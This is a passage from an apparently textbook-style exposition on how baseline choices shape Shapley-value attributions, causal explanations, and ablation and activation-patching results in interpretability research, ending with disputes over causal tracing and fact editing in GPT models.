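Suppose a doctor wants to know how much a patient's weight contributed to a prediction, and the model uses body mass index but not weight. Changing the weight entry alone would not affect the output. But knowing the patient's weight makes it easier to guess the index, and therefore the prediction. Whether weight gets any credit depends on which of two common value functions the doctor uses.

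### Conditional and interventional value functions

Both value functions fill in the unknown features at random from a population and average the model's output. Let S be the set of known features, x_S their actual values and X_rest the other features:

- **interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- **conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional version, also called marginal, averages over unknown features drawn from the whole population, regardless of the known features' values. This is the same as averaging over many baselines. The conditional version draws the unknown features only from cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

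*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an extreme case of dependence. The model f = x₁ ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both are 1 in the input to be explained.

| Features known | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

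Under the interventional version, revealing x₁ adds 1/2 in either order and revealing x₂ adds nothing, so the credits are (1/2, 0). Under the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2, because its value determines the other's. Averaging over the two orders gives credits of (1/4, 1/4).

### Should a feature that the model ignores get credit?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to estimate. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) saw this as a weakness, because features in real data are rarely independent and assuming that they are can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, they extended the method to estimate the conditional version.

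Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was itself correct. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into the program. In the world, x₂ may always equal x₁, but someone running the program can change either input separately, and changing x₂ has no effect on the output. Setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change x₁, even though observing that x₂ is 1 is evidence about x₁. The conditional credits don't violate the dummy axiom, because revealing x₂ changes the conditional value function, but they do violate the more natural rule that a feature the model ignores should get no credit.

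The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In an example from census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*) show that the method can combine "never married" with "husband". The model learned nothing about such people in training, yet its output for them affects the credits.

To see what is at stake, compare three models that give identical outputs whenever x₂ equals x₁. Again, both features are 1:

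| Model | Interventional credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The interventional credits differ only because the models would treat impossible inputs differently. An engineer debugging the program needs to know about that difference. But for someone who only cares how the models treat real people, the three models are the same, so it is odd for their explanations to differ.

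Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. The conditional version avoids those inputs, but with d features it requires estimating up to 2ᵈ different distributions from the data. The credit it assigns also depends on which features the analyst includes, even ones the model ignores.

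Chen and colleagues recommend both versions, for different purposes. In one of their examples, a model that predicts deaths doesn't use body mass index, but the conditional version gives the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. This result would mislead someone trying to find out which inputs the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a protected trait indirectly, through correlated features. Choosing the version by purpose seems the right way to settle the dispute, provided that anyone who publishes credits states which version they used.

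Software defaults often determine which version people use. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default. People may also find unrealistic assumptions easier to follow. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every unknown feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations.

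### Adding a causal graph of the inputs

Neither version accounts for which features influence which. For example, age can affect education, but not the reverse. Researchers have added this kind of knowledge to Shapley values in two ways.

Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional value function and average only over feature orders in which known causes are revealed before their effects. Restricting the orders gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three.

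Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The intervention here changes the feature in the world, not just the program's input. Changing the season would therefore change the temperature, but not vice versa.

The results depend on the graph. For the model f = x₁ with x₂ always equal to x₁, the credits for x₁ and x₂ are:

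| Why the features match | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| something else causes both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

If x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric method reveals x₂ first and so gives all the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. The causal method divides the credit between the two features, because setting either one to 1 makes the output 1. If something else causes both features, setting x₂ does not affect x₁, so the causal method gives x₂ no credit. In that case neither feature has to come first in the asymmetric method, so it splits the credit evenly, a result that Heskes and colleagues consider unrealistic.

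The choice also matters with real data. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Sex got little credit under ordinary Shapley values. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features, sex got the most credit, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. Both results could be relevant to a discrimination case, where people may disagree about whether an effect of sex through occupation should count.

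Heskes and colleagues explained a model's predictions of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. for a day in October 2012 and a day in December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted just over 6,100 rentals for one and just over 6,200 for the other. The interventional credits were nearly the same for both days and went mostly to temperature. The asymmetric credits went mainly to the season. The causal credits were divided between season and temperature, and differed between the two days because 13°C is mild for December and cool for October.

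Asymmetric values can also change when the analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent coins is heads. Each coin gets a credit of 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the first coin's credit becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1/2, even though the coins are still independent. The causal values stay at 1/4 each.

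Chen and colleagues object that the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications. Heskes and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring only a rough order of the features, plus a judgment about whether features at the same stage influence one another or share a hidden cause. But these assumptions can determine which features get credit, as the table shows, and they can't be confirmed from the model's predictions.

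### Dividing and duplicating features

A feature's credit can also change when someone records the same information in a different number of features. Suppose a door opens only for a person with a valid pass (x₁) and the right code (x₂), and a model predicts this with f = x₁ × x₂. For someone with both, compared with a baseline of neither, each feature gets a credit of 1/2.

The valid pass can also be recorded as two features, a (the person has a pass) and b (the pass is in date). The model becomes a × b × x₂. Its output changes from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three features is revealed. Each is equally likely to come last, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. The code's credit has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the door works as before.

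Duplication has the opposite effect. If two readers scan the same pass and either reading is enough, the code is decisive unless it is added first, so the code's credit rises to 2/3.

| How the pass is recorded | Model | Total credit for the pass | Credit for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| one feature | x₁ × x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| two features, both required | a × b × x₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| two features, either enough | max(a, b) × x₂ | 1/3 | 2/3 |

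If the pass is divided into k parts, all of them required, the code gets 1/(k + 1) of the credit, so an analyst could make this share as small as they liked by dividing the pass further. The symmetry axiom allows this because it gives each part recorded as a feature the same credit as the code.

The same arithmetic creates a financial incentive when companies use Shapley values to pay for training data. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) show that a provider can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting its data between two accounts. They prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make such splits unprofitable in all cases. They propose grouping accounts whose data appear to be copies and paying each group as one provider. This does not detect splits in which the accounts hold different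 data.

Grouping is easier for features than for accounts, because an analyst usually knows which features came from the same source. But the analyst has to group them before computing the credits. Aas and colleagues suggest combining the credits of dependent features afterwards, which makes an explanation easier to read. For the divided pass, however, adding the credits for a and b gives 2/3, more than the 1/2 that the pass gets as a single feature.

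Kumar and colleagues show that, under the conditional version, adding a copy of a feature can change the other features' credits even if the model ignores the copy. Take two independent fair coins, A and B, and the model A × B. When both are 1, each gets a credit of 3/8. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, A's credit rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. Two audits of the same model could therefore disagree because only one included C. Under the interventional version, C gets nothing and the other credits stay the same.

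Changing a feature's possible values can have a similar effect. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a credit of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into twelve equal ranges and replaced each age with the median age in its range. Age fell to fifth place, with a credit of 0.37, although the model was the same and still predicted a low income. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. A company could hide discrimination with such changes, which would look like ordinary data preparation.

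### Actual causes of a network's prediction

Shapley methods divide a number among features. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) instead lists every set of features that was an actual cause of a prediction under Halpern's 2015 definition. It connects a structural causal model of yes-or-no features to a trained network, so that changing one feature can change others before the network runs.

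To test a set of features, their algorithm switches each one to its opposite value. Each other feature either stays at its actual value or follows its equation. Checking every combination separately would take too long, so the algorithm leaves many of these choices open and calculates a range that must contain the network's output. If every output in the range gives the original decision, the algorithm discards all those combinations. If every output gives a different decision, the set is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes one more choice and recalculates. It starts with the smallest sets and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which satisfies the minimality clause. In the main speed test, it finished every case with up to 28 features within three minutes, though a few cases of that size in other tests took longer. It matched an exhaustive search wherever both finished.

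In their worked example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and any score of at least 0.5 counts as high risk. The applicant has high expenses and a negative cash flow, but no unsecured debt. Without the high expenses, the score would be 0.41, so they are a cause of the high-risk rating. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if unsecured debt is held at "no". Otherwise, the equations for this applicant would switch unsecured debt to "yes" when the cash flow improved, and the score would stay high.

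Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. Officials re-investigate a sample of households to look for errors in their benefits. The researchers trained a network to flag households likely to have such errors, and asked what caused each flag. The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer. The small improvement matters little here because the question is why the network flagged a household, not whether it should have.

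The network had 20 inputs. Ten were basic facts, such as whether a household had an elderly member. The other ten followed from these by rules in the federal regulations, such as whether it had an elderly or disabled member. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 different profiles, and the researchers computed the causes for each one, with and without the links between inputs:

| | With links | Inputs treated as independent |
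|---|---|---|
| Median number of causes per profile | 23 | 50 |
| Range | 18 to 96 | 18 to 475 |

Ignoring the links more than doubled the median number of causes found. Of the 1,118 causes found that way, only 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the links. In another test, on artificial data, 74.3% of the causes found without the links changed the prediction but included more features than necessary, which may explain the extra causes. For example, an analyst who ignores the links may have to change both "elderly member" and "elderly or disabled member", even though changing the first would have changed the second.

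Strobel and colleagues call 14.9% of the 1,118 causes spurious because the network still flagged the household after they changed the features in the supposed cause and recalculated the derived inputs from the rules. They caution that the figure is specific to their causal model and network. If their graph had no links, there would be nothing to recalculate, and none of the causes would be spurious. A more detailed graph could raise the figure. Two of the ten basic facts are whether a household's assets are at most $2,750 and whether they are at most $4,250. The graph has no link between them, so it allows a household to be below the lower limit and above the higher one at once.

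The figure also depends on a stricter test than Halpern's definition. Halpern's definition lets us hold every other input at its actual value, so the network receives the same input as it would if the features were independent. All 1,118 sets therefore satisfy AC2 even when the features are linked, although many are not minimal. By the stricter test, the loan applicant's negative cash flow would also be spurious, yet Strobel and colleagues count it as a cause. The stricter test makes more sense for the food programme, where the features are linked by definition. A household can't gain an elderly member and still have no "elderly or disabled member", just as an employee's raise can't change independently of the starting and current salaries.

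## Baselines in ablation and activation patching

Each input to the food-programme network was either "yes" or "no", so there was only one alternative to test. But an attention head's activation is a list of real numbers, so a researcher who wants to remove it has to choose a replacement. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways the replacement can harm the model's performance. Deletion removes information the component carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that no input produces.

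Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If replacing the component's value only deletes that information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 (the negative logarithm of the right label's probability). If the replacement is the component's value on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the information helped the classifier, because the second replacement also supplies false information.

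| Method | Replacement | Information removed | Foreign signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | all of it, and the component's average output | 0 may be a value the component never takes |
| Mean ablation | the average over a set of inputs | whatever varies across those inputs | the average may match no real input |
| Resample ablation | the value on a random input | everything about the actual input | facts about the random input |
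| Gaussian noise | the actual value plus random noise | part of it, depending on the amount of noise | a random disturbance |
| Paired prompts | the value on a closely matched input | whatever differs between the two inputs | the other input's version of the difference |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that best preserves the model's outputs | everything about the actual input | as little as any constant allows |

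Li and Janson call a method total if the replacement is independent of the input. Gaussian noise and paired prompts are only partial, because their replacements depend on the input and can keep some of its information.

### A component that always outputs about 5

Suppose a component outputs 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1, depending on the input, and the right answer's lead equals this output minus 2. Zero ablation turns a lead of about 3 into a deficit of 2. Mean ablation gives a lead of exactly 3, and patching in the component's output from another input changes the lead by at most 0.2. The component therefore looks essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under the other two methods.

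Both results are right, because the model needs a number close to 5 at that point but doesn't need the component to compute anything from the input. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) give a concrete example in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, where they cut unneeded parts out of a model. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a stored constant.

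*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is completely off, and interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in that sense.

The twelve neurons in Yavuz's experiment behave much like the component that outputs 5. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose the neurons by how much zeroing them reduced the answer margin, the logit difference between the two option letters.

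| Intervention | Change in answer margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Set them to their mean on other capital questions | 0% |
| Use values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |

The chosen neurons' activations hardly varied between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and their median distance from their own mean on the other questions was only 0.12. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours neurons like these, because a large constant output changes a lot when it becomes 0. Without the three middle rows, the evidence would look strong, because the random neurons had no effect, the individual neurons' effects added up almost exactly to the group's, and zeroing the same group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

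Yavuz finds no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular question. They could still carry information that all the questions share, such as the fact that the prompt offers two options. Values from other capital questions would preserve that information, so this experiment could not detect it.

Sometimes zero and mean ablation agree because they are nearly the same intervention. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied both to the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The two methods' accuracy losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of seven language models, and at 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The researchers computed the mean over all units in all layers, and in the five models it was around 0.0001 or smaller, so replacing an activation with it was practically zero ablation.

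The choice of baseline can be unimportant. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered the model's score on mathematical word problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. Most of what these heads contributed therefore seems to have depended on the input.

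### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation uses only values that the component actually takes, but they may not fit the rest of the network's state. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), outside the circle.

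Such a combination is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026) tested for this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by limiting each later neuron to the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside that range, although the test can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. In one demanding test on Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen optimised the interventions but barred them from the directions the model mainly uses. About 30% of the successes in that test depended on out-of-range activity.

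Gaussian noise became well known as a baseline through causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the initial vectors for a subject such as "the Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the network at a time to see which parts bring back the answer "Paris". The noise may not remove all information about the subject. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 XL, it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with an optimised constant lowered it to 8.7%.

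Researchers who patch between paired prompts choose which information to change by choosing the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, but not those that respond to English or to statements about places, because the prompts share these properties. Patching from an Italian translation instead would find where the model represents the language. A component can therefore be important for one pair of prompts and irrelevant for another.

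Patching from a paired prompt can make a component look more powerful than ablation does, because the patch also adds evidence for the other answer. Its effect depends on the difference between two activations, whereas the effect of an ablation depends only on the activation it removes. Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 to one answer's lead of 1 over another. Zeroing either component leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays the same. If each would contribute −1 on the paired prompt, patching in either value changes the lead to −0.5 and reverses the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, each patch on its own can reverse a decision that no single ablation reverses.

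There is also a mathematical reason to keep the two prompts similar. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with other components. The paper proves that the contribution of these interactions grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and is negligible when the model is nearly linear between them.

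Replacing an activation removes information but also disturbs the network, and the disturbance alone may cause the damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared mean ablation with a control that made the same change but shuffled it among the activation's coordinates. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, the two reduced accuracy almost equally, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, mean ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control, so the content of the activations clearly mattered there. MambaVision loses little accuracy from any single ablation, which limited how large the difference could be.

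### Two directions of patching

A researcher with a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt can patch in either direction. Noising puts a value from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a value from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

The two forest fires show why the results can differ. The fire that needed both lightning and a match is an AND gate, and the fire that needed only one is an OR gate. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

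| Run | A | B | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noising A changes the output of the AND gate but not of the OR gate, while denoising A changes only the output of the OR gate. The same holds for B, so a researcher who patches one component at a time needs noising to find both inputs to an AND gate and denoising to find both inputs to an OR gate. Noising a single component is the but-for test with the corrupted value as the alternative, so it misses redundant causes for the same reason as that test does.

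Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both noising and denoising on GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if they found it only by noising, as part of an OR gate if they found it only by denoising, and as additive if they found it by both. On the indirect object task, the OR gates almost always joined components that do the same job, such as a head and its backup, while the AND gates usually joined components with different jobs. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect.

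In denoising, calling a component "sufficient" means only that patching in its clean value restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an early attention head to copy "Nobel" to the next position, where a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value already reflects the head's output. In an ordinary run, the head is still necessary to produce that value.

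### Probability and logit difference

The choice of output metric can also change which component seems most important. Suppose that GPT-2 small has three plausible continuations on the indirect object task: "Mary", "John" and "the". Component A lowers the logit for "John" by 2, and component B raises the logits for both names by 1. Removing each in turn gives:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
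|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 48.8% |
| A removed | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 42.2% |
| B removed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 26.5% |

A affects the logit difference and B does not, but B affects the probability more than three times as much as A does. The logit difference measures only the choice between the names, while the probability also depends on how likely the model is to produce a name.

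The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They recommend computing several metrics and trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference is nearly linear in that stream.

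A logit difference can improve because a patch has broken the model. If the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that makes every token equally likely raises it to 0. This looks like a half recovery, although the model no longer prefers any answer. Checking the two logits separately would expose the problem.

Many ablation effects don't change accuracy. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. On both tasks, an ablation could still lower the log probability of the right answer.

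### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could perform on a task without a given component. To answer, they replace the component's activation with the constant a\* that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible to the originals, on average over the task's inputs:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the original output on input X, M(X, a) is the output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. The component's ablation gap is the average of L at a\*. Li and Janson find a\* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

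They prove that no total ablation method gives a smaller gap. Any such method draws its replacement from a distribution that does not depend on the input, so its gap is an average of the gaps for individual constants. An average can't be smaller than the smallest of those gaps.

Neuron b in the two-layer network illustrates the proof. The table uses inputs 0 to 5, and L is the squared change in the right answer's lead.

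| Replacement for b | Average squared change in lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 5, its mean | 8.7 |
| its value on a random input | 13.3 |
| its value on the input one lower | 2.2 |

Zero is an optimal constant here, and the mean does worse. The mean would be optimal if the rest of the network were linear, but b affects the lead only when b exceeds a. The paired-prompt method in the last row beats the optimal constant because it is only a partial ablation, and the replacement still indicates roughly what the actual input was.

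Li and Janson compared six ablation methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately and measured the gap as KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. In the table, "paired mean" is the component's average over the altered prompts.

| Method | Mean gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
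|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired prompts | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Using a better constant than zero eliminates about 89% of the ablation gap for the median component, although both methods remove all information about the input. Li and Janson attribute the excess gap under zero ablation to spoofing. Paired prompts and optimal ablation give similar gaps for the median component, but their mean gaps differ by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

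Optimal ablation also affects how good a circuit looks. When 1,000 connections were kept and the rest ablated, the best circuit's gap was 32% smaller under optimal ablation than under paired prompts, and 88% smaller than under resampling. In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, using an optimised constant instead of noise located the effect more sharply. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

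### Is any baseline privileged?

The best argument for optimal ablation is that every total ablation method removes the same information about the input. If one constant does less damage than another, the loss of information can't explain the extra damage. This is a good reason to prefer optimal ablation to zero, mean or resample ablation for measuring how much a component's information matters. The result still depends on the loss function and the set of inputs. If the inputs are all questions about capitals, Yavuz's neurons would appear as unimportant under optimal ablation as they did under mean ablation, because replacing them with their mean already preserves the answers.

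Optimising a constant might also preserve the model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think it is small for complex tasks, since unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Liu and Chen found some reason for caution when they added pathways to language models that were inactive on every test prompt, then optimised interventions to produce a chosen answer. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the added pathways when those pathways produced activity outside individual neurons' normal ranges. Optimal ablation may be less prone to this problem because it fits one constant to many inputs and has a different goal, but it also rewards any route that gives the right output.

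Researchers use paired prompts because they often want to study a specific piece of information, such as which landmark a sentence names, rather than everything a component carries. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching with these pairs usually keeps the network closer to its normal states than ablation does. The main drawback is having to construct the pairs. Changing a name is easy, but Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may not exist for broader behaviours. The replacement can also retain partial information, and the other prompt adds a signal of its own.

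No baseline is best for all of these purposes. An engineer who plans to delete a head without replacing it should use zero ablation, even though much of the damage may come from losing a constant. The choice between optimal ablation and paired prompts matters much more for claims about the size of an effect than for ranking components on the indirect object task, where the two methods' rankings have a correlation of 0.907.

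## Published disagreements over factual recall and indirect object identification

Several teams studying how language models recall facts and how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object have named different causes for each. Sometimes one team's result refutes another's conclusion. More often, the teams changed different variables or used different baselines, so both results can be right.

### Causal tracing of facts

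In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts that the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added noise to the initial vectors for the subject, three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, then restored some of the clean run's activations.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 regained 8.7 percentage points. To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the best ten MLP layers regained 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

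They then restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. The lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that they act through the MLPs above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token. This pattern is an average and has exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

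The result held in larger models and with two other kinds of noise, although the effects were smaller. But all of these checks used noise rather than replacing the subject with a different one.

### Replacing the noise with another subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the noise with swapped subjects. They collected 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and used one prompt of each pair as the corrupted version of the other. They restored five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher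 with noise.

The choice of metric affected which token seemed important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When noise was used with logit difference, the last token mattered less than the middle ones. Swapping the subjects therefore weakens the evidence for particular layers but strengthens it for the last token.

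The number of layers restored together also matters. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring three, five or ten layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the peak from adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a block may stop corrupted information from passing between its layers, or that the layers may jointly do something none can do alone. In either case, the result applies to the block and does not identify a layer within it.

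Meng and colleagues also found that single layers did very little. Their claim that the middle layers help to restore an answer after noise still holds, but the swapped prompts contradict any broader claim that these layers stand out however a researcher disrupts the subject. A swap is a harder test in one respect, because the restored layers have to outweigh the information about Kyoto in the rest of the network. Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak, though. When GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, Zhang and Nanda found peaks up to four times sharper with swapped numbers than with noise.

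### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model associates a subject with a new answer, such as the Space Needle with Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding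 the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

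Tracing helped most when the editing task used the same noise as the tracing. In that task, the researchers garbled the subject and edited the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and the structural equations support this conclusion. Tracing sets an activation to a chosen value in one run, while editing changes the weights and so replaces one of the model's equations in all later runs. A new equation in layer 6 can override information that layer 16 would normally supply. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but not that the layer held the fact before the edit. This criticism does not refute the tracing results,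 but it means that successful editing is not evidence for them.

### How Wang and colleagues found their circuit

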